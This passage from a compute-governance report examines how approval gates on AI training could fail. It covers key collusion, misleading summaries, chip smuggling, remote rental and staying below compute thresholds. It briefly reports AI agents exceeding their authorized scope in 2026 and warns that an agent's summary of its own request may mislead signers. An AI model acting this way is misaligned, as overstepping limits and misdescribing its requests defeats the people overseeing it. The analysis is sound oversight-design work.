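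Keeping several keys in one place has a similar effect. If three of the six countries in Foster's plan hired the same contractor to run their signing equipment, an intruder at the contractor would need only one more country to reach the required four.

A gate on training is exposed to this weakness because a person can't tell from a fingerprint what a program does. The signer reads a summary and trusts that it describes the program with that fingerprint. In the gate built on Slurm, each signer computes the fingerprint on their own computer, which would catch a swapped request but not a misleading summary of a program too long to read. AI agents exceeded their authorized scope in 2026, so an agent's summary of its own request deserves particular suspicion.

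Public records of cryptocurrency transfers exposed this theft quickly and let investigators follow the money, but did not bring it back. Within days, according to the FBI, the thieves had converted some of it into other currencies and spread it across thousands of addresses. The bureau could only ask exchanges and other companies to block transactions with those addresses. Someone who copied a trained model would leave much less evidence to follow.

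Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced its access credentials. *The Bybit Hack of 2025*, an analysis by the American law firm Paul Hastings, says the theft exposed gaps in the industry's practices. When the firm wrote it, neither the Dubai regulator considering Bybit's licence nor its French counterpart had yet taken public action.

### Approvers who were in on the fraud

Two of the employees responsible for refusing bad loans at Colonial Bank, an American lender, joined a fraud. Colonial financed a Florida company, Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, by buying stakes in the mortgages it issued. Colonial's staff were supposed to make sure that the mortgages existed and that the company had not already sold them to somebody else.

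From 2002, Lee Farkas, chairman of the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, ran up overdrafts at Colonial Bank, and bank insiders helped him hide them. The insiders later let his company sell mortgages to the bank that were worthless or already belonged to other investors. Colonial failed in August 2009. Catherine Kissick, who ran its mortgage warehouse lending division, and Teresa Kelly, an operations supervisor who worked for her, pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Farkas in 2011. The US Justice Department described the scheme as a fraud of more than $2.9 billion.

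Two people can defeat any two-person rule if they agree to break it, and in this case one was also the other's boss. If the chief executive of an AI company wanted a forbidden training run, the officers who hold its signing keys would be in Kelly's position.

The records did not expose the fraud for years because the conspirators produced them. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the bank's accounts for part of that time and missed the fraud. In 2017 a federal judge found the firm negligent, partly because it had not looked at the documents behind the mortgages. The firm later paid $335 million to settle with the government's deposit insurer.

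An inspector of AI training could make the same mistake by checking a developer's approvals only against the developer's own job logs, rather than against records that insiders would find harder to falsify, such as another company's electricity bills.

### Chips that moved and chips that stayed put

Export controls are only partly comparable to approval gates, because a chip works without an export licence, but they show where buyers turn when they need permission to buy chips.

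Some buyers turn to smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips without the required licences. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to complete the example run in roughly 18 months. The sellers misdescribed the goods in their paperwork, so the official records were wrong until investigators checked them against the shipments.

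Smuggling is a good argument for putting the gate in the chip, since a smuggler's customer would simply install a different scheduler.

Other customers could use chips without moving them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as American rules tightened in the early 2020s. An October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether a Chinese company could rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example. Many data centre operators in the region seem to have assumed it could.

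It is debatable whether this was evasion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that the rentals have been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that the "service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations. The law firm adds that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A data centre operator who had followed the published advice would have good reason to feel unfairly treated.

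The rule of 19 November 2026 on such rentals sets a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' top speed, for any one Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they share resources or workloads, and that access through an intermediary also counts. The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner later rents them to such customers.

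The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that the limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A customer with 750 of the example's chips would need more than ten years to finish the example run, so a single rental below the limit would not be a practical way to train a very large model. To match the example cluster, a customer would have to rent from about 134 data centres at once. This would break the rule if the sites worked on the same job, but each operator would see less than 1% of that job.

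The rule depends heavily on knowing who the customer is. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers, keep records of the answers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that a licence is also required if someone else uses the chips to train a model and then supplies it to a restricted company. This stops a Chinese company from hiring a foreign one to do its training, but only if the data centre finds out who will get the model.

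Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the exemption on the ground that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, and the customer states what they will be used for. To check that statement, an operator would need something like the workload certificates that Baker and colleagues propose.

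Operators who were already renting to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face limits on future exports. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

Trade statistics gave the first public sign of the problem, showing that countries with little AI industry of their own were importing unexpectedly large numbers of chips. The statistics could not show who was using them. An approval gate in the chip would cover rented clusters as well as owned ones, because the chip would require a signature regardless of who was paying. The key holders would still have to find out who was behind each request, and a front company could deceive them as easily as it could deceive a data centre operator.

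### Models trained below the threshold

Several laws and policies apply only above a certain amount of training compute, and a gate limited to the largest runs would also need a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that models below such thresholds can match the abilities of models above them.

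A developer can stay below a gate's compute threshold by starting from an existing model, so that much of the training happened earlier and perhaps at another company. It can also use more compute when running the model, for example by having it attempt a question many times and choosing the best answer. Ansari estimates that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one attempt might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. The smaller run would take about seven hours on the example cluster and would not need a signature under a gate set at 10^26.

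Saving compute in training this way makes every answer take more compute. Suppose each answer takes an extra 10^16 FLOP, about 25 seconds of work for one of the example's chips. The extra computing would exceed the amount saved in training after about 10 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of customers would reach that number quickly and might prefer the larger training run. A small group that wanted the model for one dangerous project would never come near it. The threshold is therefore easiest to avoid for the users a regulator would worry about most.

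This argument concerns what developers could do and is not evidence that any of them has deliberately stayed below a threshold. Most developers want smaller and cheaper models for ordinary commercial reasons. An inspector with perfect records of chip use would see that the seven-hour run broke no rule, but could not determine the motive from those records.

The FlexHEG proposal would count computing per model, which would cover developers who build on their own earlier models. It would cover openly released models only if the count included training done by others. In that case, a university might need approval to make a small change to a very large open model, even if the work took only an afternoon. Neither way of counting covers the computing used to run the model.

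Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen and add controls at the point where people use a model, such as monitoring by the companies that host it. Fifteen of the twenty controls in the paper rely on technology already in commercial use. Ansari rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.
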